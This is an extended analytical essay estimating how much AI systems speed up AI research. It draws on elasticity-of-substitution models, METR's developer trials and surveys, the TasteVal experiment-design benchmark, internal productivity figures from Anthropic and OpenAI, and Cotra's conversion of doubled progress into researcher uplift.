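Davidson thinks that a ceiling below ten is implausible and that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. Davidson also thinks values in this range give similar predictions until labor has grown about 100,000-fold, but the table shows a threefold difference when labor has grown 1,000-fold. The ceiling also depends on the weight given to compute. At 75 percent, roughly compute's share of research spending at MiniMax, the ceiling falls from 6 to about 2 when σ is 0.71, and from 32 to about 4 when σ is 0.83.

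Davidson objects that the ratio of labor to capital varies only about twofold in the manufacturing studies, whereas automated research could change it by a factor of thousands. The studies also measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey in which the median guess among eight AI researchers was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. These are good reasons to distrust the figure of 0.7, but they don't establish a better estimate.

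Davidson's other reasons are specific to AI. One is that researchers can often learn from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of the frontier scale is informative enough, a company can run 1,000 tests with the compute for one full-sized run. Reflection AI did this successfully with its ladder of small models. But the Transformer's advantage over older networks grew with scale, so a small test would have understated it. Small tests also stop helping after a while if they always have to be a thousandth of the frontier scale, because the compute they need grows as fast as the compute for the largest runs. Small experiments would prevent a bottleneck only if researchers kept finding ways to learn from ever smaller fractions of the frontier scale.

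More efficient software also lets a company run more experiments on the same chips. If it halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the company can run twice as many experiments on such models. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that better algorithms have made both experiments and training runs more efficient in the past. A company that adds research labor could then run more experiments too, even without new hardware.

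In Whitfill and Wu's second version, this advantage disappears. The company uses the more efficient software to train a better model, and its experiments have to become more ambitious too, so it can run no more of them than before. It could run more by keeping its models at the same level for a while and using the compute it saves for research, but that would delay better models, including models that are better at doing research.

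AI might also get more out of each experiment by designing it better or stopping it early when it is going badly. Chan and colleagues cite research in which AI systems were sometimes better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would work. But the gain from choosing experiments better is limited by how many are wasted now. If three-quarters of today's experiments are a waste of compute, perfect choices would make research at most four times as fast. No AI company has published an estimate of how many are wasted.

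Davidson adds that progress could continue if even one route to better AI avoids the bottleneck. If large experiments become too expensive, AI could work on the software around a model or on generating better training data. This would help only if some route needs little compute and can improve AI enough, and data work often needs a lot of compute.

Overall, Davidson gave a 10 to 40 percent chance that software progress would raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware, despite compute bottlenecks. I find the argument that substitution is easier in AI research than in a factory convincing, but it doesn't rule out an elasticity of substitution (σ) below 1.

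### Ten million times the compute

Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, use the history of AI to argue against a low σ. By 2025, researchers had more than ten million times as much compute as in 2012, when the image-recognition program AlexNet helped start the current era of AI. The labor in AI research grew far less. Even at 1.6-fold a year, the recent growth rate of OpenAI's staff, it would have grown only about 280-fold in 12 years.

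If σ were low, such uneven growth should have made adding more of one input almost useless. Suppose labor and compute were equally important in 2012 and σ was 0.71. Then doubling research compute in 2025 would have increased research effort by less than 1 percent, which is hard to believe given that OpenAI was on course to spend about $9 billion on research and development compute that year. If the two were instead equally important in 2025, doubling the number of researchers in 2012 would have increased research effort by less than 1 percent, which is also hard to believe.

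Greenblatt makes a related argument with three imaginary companies:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality | none above today's median | as today | all world-class |

All three companies have the same total compute. AutomatedCorp's 50 years of work take only one calendar year because its AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieved. If losing that much labor is so damaging, gaining it should help about as much, and Greenblatt's best guess is that AutomatedCorp would make progress 20 times as fast as NormalCorp. The example already allows for a severe parallelization penalty, with a λ of about 0.7 for going from 800 people to 4,000 and only 0.3 for going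 from 4,000 to 200,000.

One reply is that losing much of an input can hurt more than gaining more of it helps. Greenblatt and Lifland give the example of a wheat farm, which would suffer badly with a hundredth of its water but gain little from 100 times as much. AI companies may similarly have hired people until the benefits of labor and compute were in balance. Greenblatt doubts this because the amount of compute has already changed so much without either input becoming useless. Companies also can't hire people who think 50 times as fast, so nobody has found out whether the benefits of speed stop near human speed.

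The more serious reply is to count experiments near the scale of the largest training runs instead of total compute. Compute grew ten-million-fold, but the largest runs also grew enormously, so the number of such experiments may hardly have changed. The ratio of labor to experiments would then have changed much less than the ratio of labor to compute, and a low σ would fit the historical record.

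Davidson answers that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen sharply, because the largest runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips. If these experiments were a bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed. That argument works for the world as a whole, but a single company may have kept its number of experiments steady. If it spends 100 times as much on both research and its largest run, it can run the same number of experiments at a thousandth of that run's size. The history is therefore strong evidence that labor can partly replace raw compute, but much weaker evidence that it can replace frontier experiments.

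### Greenblatt's working rule

For smaller changes, the exact value of σ matters less than how much weight labor gets. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives Greenblatt's rule of thumb:

progress in algorithms ∝ (speed of labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

"Speed of labor" means how fast the existing staff work, so 2 means that everyone does everything twice as fast. The exponents add up to 1 because Greenblatt reasons that staff working four times as fast, with four times the compute for experiments, would make progress four times as fast. The formula is a Cobb-Douglas function, which assumes a σ of 1. Greenblatt chose that form partly because of the argument from history, but the split between 0.55 and 0.45 is a judgment. Greenblatt also finds exponents on labor of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, and trusts the rule only for changes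 of less than about 30-fold.

If staff work four times as fast and compute stays the same, algorithms improve about 2.15 times as fast. Greenblatt attributes two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, so overall progress is about 1.75 times as fast. The result depends heavily on the exponent:

| Exponent on labor | Overall progress if staff work 4 times as fast | Speed of labor needed to double overall progress |
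|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 21 times |
| 0.55 | 1.75 times | 5.3 times |
| 0.7 | 2.1 times | 3.7 times |

Cotra estimates that researchers would have to work ten times as fast to double overall progress, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.4. The choice of exponent therefore affects any explanation of the recent speedup at Anthropic.

The parallelization penalty makes the rule's answer too high if "four times the labor" means four times as many people or agents. With Davidson's λ of 0.7, ten times as many researchers would improve algorithms about 2.4 times as fast, compared with 3.5 times if the original researchers worked ten times as fast.

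### An estimate from computer vision

Greenblatt's split is close to an older one based on data. In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) examined 136 computer vision models, 96 for image classification and 40 for object detection. For each, they compared the improvement over earlier models with the compute used and the "human capital" of the research team. To measure human capital, they trained a neural network on about 49,000 machine learning publications to predict a paper's citation count and its journal's prestige from information such as the authors' earlier publications.

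Combining both tasks, they found that 1 percent more compute was associated with 0.15 to 0.18 percent faster progress, and 1 percent more human capital with 0.28 to 0.30 percent faster progress. Labor's share of the combined effect was 63 to 66 percent. Across all their models it ranged from 56 to 71 percent, so Greenblatt's figure of 55 percent is just below the range.

The size of the effect differs more. By these estimates, quadrupling human capital makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, compared with 2.15 times by Greenblatt's rule. But human capital has no natural unit, and a team with four times the score doesn't necessarily work four times as fast, so I wouldn't choose between the rules on this basis.

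Besiroglu and colleagues also estimated σ and got values very close to 1 for every version of their model. This supports the Cobb-Douglas form, but their method approximates the CES formula around a σ of 1, so it is less reliable if the true value is far from 1. They also counted the compute used to train each published model, not all the experiments that led to it. A larger model can score better even if nobody has learned anything new about algorithms, so the study can't show whether researchers with more time to think would need fewer experiments.

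### A test large enough to tell

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* recommends that AI companies publish how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI systems that do research. This would replace Whitfill and Wu's fixed ratio with real figures. It would also help to know how large each company's experiments were relative to its biggest training run, and how often their results held up at full scale. The first version of Whitfill and Wu's model would be more realistic if useful experiments stayed the same size while training runs grew, and the second would be more realistic if experiments grew in proportion to training runs.

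Companies could also measure substitution directly, and Whitfill and Wu plan to run randomized trials. A small trial would probably tell them little. With equal weights and fixed compute, the CES formula gives these increases in research effort:

| σ | Twice the labor | Ten times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 times | 1.8 times |
| 1 | 1.41 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 | 1.46 times | 4.3 times |

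Doubling a team's labor would barely show whether compute is a severe bottleneck or labor can easily replace it, because research output varies so widely between projects. A tenfold increase would show the difference much more clearly. Hiring that many people for a trial is impractical, but a company could give some teams many more AI agents. It would have to keep the compute for experiments separate from the compute that runs the agents.

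## What trials, surveys and tests show about AI speeding up engineers

AI can make engineers faster long before it can replace them. Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI tools multiply the work a researcher gets done in a given time, so an uplift of 2 doubles it. AI companies have measured uplift among their own staff, but outside evidence is easier to check, and it changed a great deal between early 2025 and late 2026.

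### Slower with AI in early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the oldest and most careful measurement, a randomized trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen developers completed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

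The developers listed their tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. Settling the tasks first avoids a common problem in such studies, which is that AI can increase the number of lines of code or code changes without getting more work done. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. They mainly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

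Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent. The raw averages differed by 34 percent, but the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, and the 19 percent estimate corrects for that. The developers could tell fairly well which tasks would take longest, but they had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and even afterward they thought it had cut it by 20 percent. Economics experts had predicted a saving of 39 percent, and machine learning experts 38 percent.

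Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, knew their own code so well that AI helped little, and worked on large, complicated projects. The AI was unreliable and lacked access to each project's unwritten rules. Developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. The trial was too small to prove any one of these explanations. The explanations about familiar code and large, complicated projects suggest that people starting a small project, or working in unfamiliar code, might have saved time with the same tools.

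A related test helps separate coding from integration, the work of fitting new code into an existing system. In METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI agent did some of the trial's tasks alone, and its code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a manual review. In these early results, the agent could often write the central piece of code, but it typically left out documentation and important tests or broke the project's style rules, so a person would have had to finish the job.

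METR calls the 19 percent result a snapshot of early-2025 AI in one setting. Time horizons have since grown nearly 50-fold, so the trial is a poor guide to current tools. Its finding that people can misjudge their own speedup by about 40 percentage points is more likely to still hold.

### How the developers spent their time

By Amdahl's law, faster coding speeds up only the part of the job that is coding. The trial provides some evidence on how large that part is because the developers recorded their screens. Becker and colleagues labeled 143 hours of video in steps of about ten seconds and used 84 of those hours in their analysis. The labels distinguish writing code from reading, testing and debugging, managing the software environment, prompting an AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output.

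With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4 percent waiting for the AI, and they also had to write prompts. If the reviewing and waiting had taken no time, a task that took 19 percent longer with AI would have taken only about 4 percent longer. This estimate is rough because the usable recordings covered only 74 tasks.

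The recordings leave out much of an engineer's week. Participants submitted only programming tasks and had to split up any that would take more than two hours, so the recordings include little planning of large systems or discussion of what to build. Suppose programming tasks take half of an engineer's week, and writing code takes 60 percent of that half. Even instant coding would then save only 30 percent of the week, making the engineer about 1.4 times as productive. That limit rises when AI also takes over reading, testing and debugging, as newer agents do.

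### Why the follow-up trial broke down

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools. METR (2026) reports results from 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4 percent less. Neither result rules out a slowdown, since the confidence intervals ran from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more for the returning developers, and from 15 percent less to 9 percent more for the new recruits.

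METR considers even these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. A pay cut from $150 an hour to $50 probably made these problems worse.

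In an invented example, a developer has nine tasks that each take two hours by hand and 1.8 hours with AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 18.2, a saving of 52 percent. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, the trial records a saving of only 10 percent.

Measuring time had also become harder. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, so they struggled to say how many hours a task had taken.

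METR thinks the true savings were probably larger than the measured ones, but calls the data "only very weak evidence" for how large. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) is more confident about the direction and says the data suggest that recent models cause "material acceleration". Assigning each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but even fewer might agree to take part.

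### Three times as fast, perhaps twice as valuable

Surveys don't require people to give up AI, but they depend on people judging its effect correctly. From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and founders, and published the results in May. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When asked instead how much more value they produced with AI, respondents gave median answers of 1.4 to 2 times as much, depending on the wording.

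Measuring speed gives a higher answer than measuring the value of output because people change what they work on. A researcher with an AI agent might build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand, though the project hardly needs it. Suppose the researcher spends 20 hours a week on important analysis, at 1.5 times the old speed, and 20 hours on dashboards, at 4.5 times the old speed. Doing all this by hand would take 30 + 90 = 120 hours, so the researcher is working three times as fast. But if an hour of building dashboards by hand is only a third as valuable as an hour of analysis by hand, the week's output is worth 30 + 30 = 60 hours of the old analysis, or 1.5 times the value of a 40-hour week without AI.

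Speedup can also understate AI's value, for instance when AI makes an important task possible for the first time. METR expects speedup to overstate value on balance, and regards value as closer to what matters for AI research.

The value figures are probably too high as well. In the first trial, developers thought AI had cut their time to 80 percent of what it would have been without AI, but it had actually raised it to 119 percent, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey's respondents did the same, their true speedup was about 2 rather than 3. Nobody knows whether the error is still that large, but there are signs that it hasn't disappeared. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier result, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed gains of tenfold or more on at least two questions. Only two had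 public work to inspect, and METR was confident that both had overstated the value.

The sample could also be unrepresentative, because only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed took part. Respondents recalled that AI had increased the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025, when developers in the first trial were working more slowly with it. These results could both be right, because they come from different people and different measures, but the contrast is another reason for caution. METR nevertheless finds the average answers plausible.

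Under Greenblatt's rule of thumb, a gain of 1.4 to 2 times for each researcher would make overall AI progress only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast, if compute stayed the same and the gain had the same effect as researchers working that much faster.

### Choosing the next experiment

The trials tested programming, but AI companies also need people who can decide which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill separately in October. A model or a human expert designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI coder, Claude Opus 4.8, did all the programming. The eight tasks were in areas such as choosing pretraining data, fine-tuning models and defending them against hostile prompts. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip.

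At least two of the 24 recruited experts tried each task, and models were compared with the best attempt. The experts had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and were paid to study the relevant research before starting. If the best expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model reached it in 20, the model was twice as efficient.

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts (95 percent confidence interval: 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

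The quality of the final results improved more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. One likely reason for the difference is that progress on a task slows as the easy improvements run out, so a model that finishes slightly ahead of an expert may have reached the expert's final score much earlier. The slower trend may matter more for a company trying to build a better model than any that exists.

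This result is relevant to whether research labor can replace compute, because Opus 5.5 needed less compute than experts who already chose well. Extra thinking may also help. When Jaffe and Sherburn made the older Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments, it became about 1.4 times as efficient and cost 53 percent more, though the estimate is uncertain enough that the true gain could be zero. Thinking also uses chips, so the extra thinking partly replaces one kind of compute with another.

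The tasks were easier in some ways than research at an AI company, because each had a fast, reliable score and all the experiments fit on a single chip. In four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scoring method. This roughly halved the efficiency of both models they tested, though with so few tasks the drop could have been due to chance. The experts had been able to use the score, so this comparison put the models at a disadvantage. At the recent rate of improvement, a halving would set models back by only about three months.

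Models were also worse than experts at judging whether a result was real. The strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. An AI classifier found no truly new idea in the 540 model submissions it examined or in the experts' submissions, so the tasks may simply have rewarded good combinations of known methods.

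Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster trend into the AI Futures Model, assuming it would continue and apply to research at AI companies. The model's estimated chance of runaway progress from better research taste alone rose from 51 to 88 percent, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast.

### Deciding what is worth testing

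TasteVal gave every participant a problem to solve. METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, added tasks much longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America. It also included the test in which models had to come up with something worth measuring. The models designed no useful evaluations.

That failure is compatible with the TasteVal result, because a model can be very good at raising a score someone else chose and still be bad at deciding what the score should measure.

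Each study covers only some of the work involved in building a model:

| Evidence | Work it covers | Important work it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues' trial and the follow-up | Coding and integration in existing projects | Choosing experiments, data work |
| METR's survey | Whatever respondents did at work | It gives no separate uplift for each kind of work |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Choosing and interpreting experiments, some of them on pretraining data | Choosing problems, large-scale engineering |
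| METR's November update | Long checkable tasks, designing evaluations | Working with a team on a large system |

The evidence is thinnest for data work. TasteVal includes the choice of pretraining data, but Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details of individual tasks secret so that future models can't train on them. They also say that a model's efficiency often differs between tasks by factors of ten or more, so an average of 2.3 could include a poor result on data. The nearest other evidence is METR's test of evaluation design. If AI companies see the same weakness in their own models, they will depend more and more on the people who design and check the tasks as coding gets faster and experiments improve.

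## What Anthropic and OpenAI have measured inside their own research

AI companies can study their own research much more closely than outside researchers can in a trial, because they have records of code changes, experiments and unreleased models. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began publishing some of this information. Both companies choose what to publish, which makes METR's 11-week review of Anthropic's data useful.

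### Eight times as much code

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day into the company's shared codebase as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Anthropic's model Claude could run code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026 as agents worked alone for longer. By May, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the merged code.

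Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. The company also polled 130 research staff in March. The median respondent said they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had judged an earlier survey of Anthropic staff to be weak evidence, partly because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and people are bad at judging their own speedup.

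Some of the extra code did work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Anthropic would probably never have assigned anyone to the job, so the estimate shouldn't be read as four years of labor saved.

Other work was clearly holding up research. A routine upgrade once began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. Claude found the setting that caused the crashes in about two hours, while a person would normally have needed two or three days. A fault like that can leave chips idle, so a quick fix may be worth far more than the engineer's time it saves.

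Claude has also improved at running experiments. In one of Anthropic's regular tests, a model speeds up the code that trains a small AI model as much as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. In principle, this kind of labor replaces compute directly, because faster code gets more training out of the same chips. But engineers have already spent years optimizing the software for large training runs, so that software probably has much less room for improvement.

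The evidence on research judgment is weaker. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction and asked models what they would do next. In 64 percent of cases, another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, this doesn't show that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers.

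Anthropic argues that judgment may matter less than people think, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and inventions like the Transformer are years apart. If so, a shortage of people to do routine engineering and run experiments was holding research back before AI took over much of that work. Anthropic expects human review to become the next bottleneck if people can't check code as fast as Claude writes it.

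### From lines of code to research output

In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated how writing eight times as much code would affect a researcher's total output. Kwa presented the conclusion as a personal opinion that others at METR disagree with.

The simplest version treats research as a combination of code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues:

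research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI, and Kwa took it to be half. If code output rises eightfold and other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. This is a Cobb-Douglas function, but the elasticity here is between a researcher's code and the rest of the researcher's work, not between labor and compute.

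Kwa then replaced it with the more general CES function and assumed that researchers divide their time in the best way. The answer barely changed:

| Elasticity between code and other work | How much faster an hour of coding must be | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
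| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

When the elasticity is low, extra code is of little use without more of the other work, so researchers shift time away from coding. They would still produce eight times as much code only if AI had made coding extremely fast, which would free a lot of time for other work. When the elasticity is high, researchers spend nearly all their time on coding, so a much smaller speedup can explain the eightfold rise. The difference in coding speedup nearly cancels the difference in time spent on coding.

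They cancel this well only because the increase happened to be about eightfold. For elasticities near 1, Kwa's approximation is

change in ln U ≈ β(1 − β) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × (σ − 1)

U is the researcher uplift, M is the factor by which code output has increased, and σ is the elasticity. The term in square brackets is 0 when M is about 7.4 and only 0.08 when M is 8. If code output had risen 50-fold, the CES formulas would give an uplift of 3.7 with an elasticity of 0.5 and 13.5 with an elasticity of 2. The method will therefore become less reliable if code output keeps growing, because the estimated uplift will depend more on the elasticity.

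The result depends much more on β, the share of their time that researchers spent coding, and β is a guess. The Cobb-Douglas uplift would be 1.9 if that share had been 30 percent and 4.3 if it had been 70 percent.

The new code may also be less valuable than the old. Kwa considered three ways this could happen:

- **AI helps most with unimportant code.** If AI speeds up low-stakes code much more than high-stakes code, the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7.
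- **AI writes longer code.** In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers who did tasks both with and without AI added roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use it, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.6. Dividing eight by 1.8 leaves about 4.4 times as much real code. Together with the adjustment for unimportant code, this gives an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1.
- **People write code that is barely worth having.** Kwa mentions colleagues at METR who redid a project's entire statistical method for a single check.

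To see how much the last problem could matter, suppose half of the new code is worth only a tenth as much per line as ordinary code. The eightfold increase is then equivalent to 4.4 times as much ordinary code, and the simple formula gives an uplift of 2.1. If the code is also 1.8 times as long as it needs to be, the uplift falls to about 1.6.

Longer code can't explain the whole increase. According to Kwa, output per person was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the quarter after that. AI was already writing most of the code when output was 2.5 times the old level, and later models don't seem to write much more verbose code. Kwa's calculation also leaves out any help AI gives with work other than coding. If that work went 1.3 times as fast, the uplift would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding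 agents alone.

In April, Anthropic had said that AI was still "well short" of doubling its pace of progress. That is compatible with Kwa's estimate, because researchers also need compute. Greenblatt's rule gives labor an exponent of 0.55, so an uplift of 2.8 would make algorithms improve about 1.8 times as fast. Overall progress, which also includes gains from larger training runs, would be about 1.5 times as fast. On this account, labor had been a serious limit on progress but not the only one.

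The eightfold increase in code also suggests that researchers had plenty of useful code left to write. If ideas had been the only bottleneck, they would have had little reason to write so much more. That inference is weaker if people write more code simply because it has become easy or fun.

### Agent workdays at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) came out in two parts, *The view inside OpenAI* in September and *The jagged frontier* in November. In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

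OpenAI's research division was running 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday, where an agent workday is eight hours of running time. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, points out that this measures how long agents run, not what they achieve. A day an agent spends on a failed experiment counts as much as a day that produces a discovery. If a new model did the same jobs in half the time, the figure would fall to about 1.6, even though the researchers would be better off.

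The figure does show that researchers often have several agents working at once. OpenAI reported that the researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but warned that overall progress probably wouldn't rise as fast as these numbers, because AI research has many possible bottlenecks. People still set priorities and decide which results to pursue.

The November report is more informative because it estimates how often agents finish what researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures for tasks that agents completed without human help:

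| Length of task for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Researchers decide which tasks to delegate to agents, so the change in the success rate over time is hard to interpret. The rate would rise even without better models if researchers learned which tasks suit agents, and it would understate the models' improvement if researchers began delegating harder tasks.

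A 46 percent success rate saves less than 46 percent of the labor, because the researcher also spends time assigning tasks and checking results. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, and giving it to an agent and checking the result takes half an hour. When the agent fails, the researcher has to do the whole task anyway. At March's success rate, the researcher would have spent an average of 2.8 hours per task, barely less than by hand. At October's 46 percent, the average would have been 2.1 hours, which makes the researcher 1.4 times as fast. This estimate is a little pessimistic, because a failed attempt often contains something useful.

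The averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. EconoTimes reports a success rate of 79 percent for monitoring training runs but only 25 percent for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a trained model. This software affects research as well as customers, because a model has to produce huge numbers of attempts during reinforcement learning. In the same three-hour example, researchers would do the monitoring 2.7 times as fast but write the inference code 1.1 times as fast.

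A team that used to divide its time equally between monitoring and inference code would now work about 1.5 times as fast overall and spend 71 percent of its time on inference code. Engineers who can write that code are therefore more of a bottleneck than before. Monitoring was probably not the scarcest work, because ordinary software could already handle most failures, as it did for Llama 3.

A company that replaces scarce engineers with coding agents needs more compute to run them. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day, which would come to nearly $6 million per person over 250 working days.

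### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In November, METR published an assessment of whether Anthropic's models are improving faster, which code counts and agent workdays don't show. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people working on it from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

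METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, explaining that it wanted to hold back confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its own findings depended on that material.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast on this index since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz notes that the estimate rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 when METR could include the latest internal models.

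Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give speedups from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the speedup was only 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the improvement since then, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, so it applies less to messier work.

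METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would make it about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). This matches the factor that Lifland and colleagues inferred from the report.

The speedup brought Anthropic close to a threshold in its own safety policy. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company publicly described its research as significantly faster because of AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks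 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck for the next year. These findings support the view that a labor shortage had been holding Anthropic back, but much less strongly if the true speedup is closer to 1.4. They are little evidence about data work, because the public figures don't separate it from other work.

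### From doubled progress to tenfold labor

If overall progress has doubled, researchers must have sped up by much more than that. Cotra estimated by how much, but took no part in METR's assessment and didn't see the unredacted version.

Let c be the yearly progress from larger training runs and a the progress from better algorithms. Total progress is then c + a. If the total doubles and c stays the same, algorithms have to contribute 2a + c, so they must improve faster by a factor of

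2 + c/a

With Greenblatt's two-thirds share for algorithms, c/a is one-half and the factor is 2.5. If c and a are equal, the factor is 3. Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 reasonable, but uses 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Cotra then assumes a Cobb-Douglas function that gives labor and research compute equal weight, so with compute fixed, the pace of algorithmic improvement is proportional to the square root of labor. Doubling or tripling that pace therefore requires a labor uplift of 4x to 9x.

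A company that moves faster uses up the easy improvements sooner, so it needs more and more labor to maintain the new pace. The human workforce is growing at about its old rate, so AI has to supply the difference. Cotra thinks the uplift may have to be about 10 after several months of faster progress. Cotra calls this estimate very uncertain but notes that Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12.

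Because of the parallelization penalty, hiring ten times as many researchers would not match a tenfold uplift. Anthropic would need about 27 times as many people with Davidson's λ of 0.7, and about 170 times as many with the λ of 0.45 from the COCOMO II example. Cotra doubts that any amount of hiring could have matched the uplift.

The chain squares its starting figure, so errors in that figure grow quickly. The table applies Cotra's method to several of METR's figures, before adjusting for ideas getting harder to find. In each range, the lower number is the result if algorithms provide two-thirds of progress, and the higher number is the result if they provide half.

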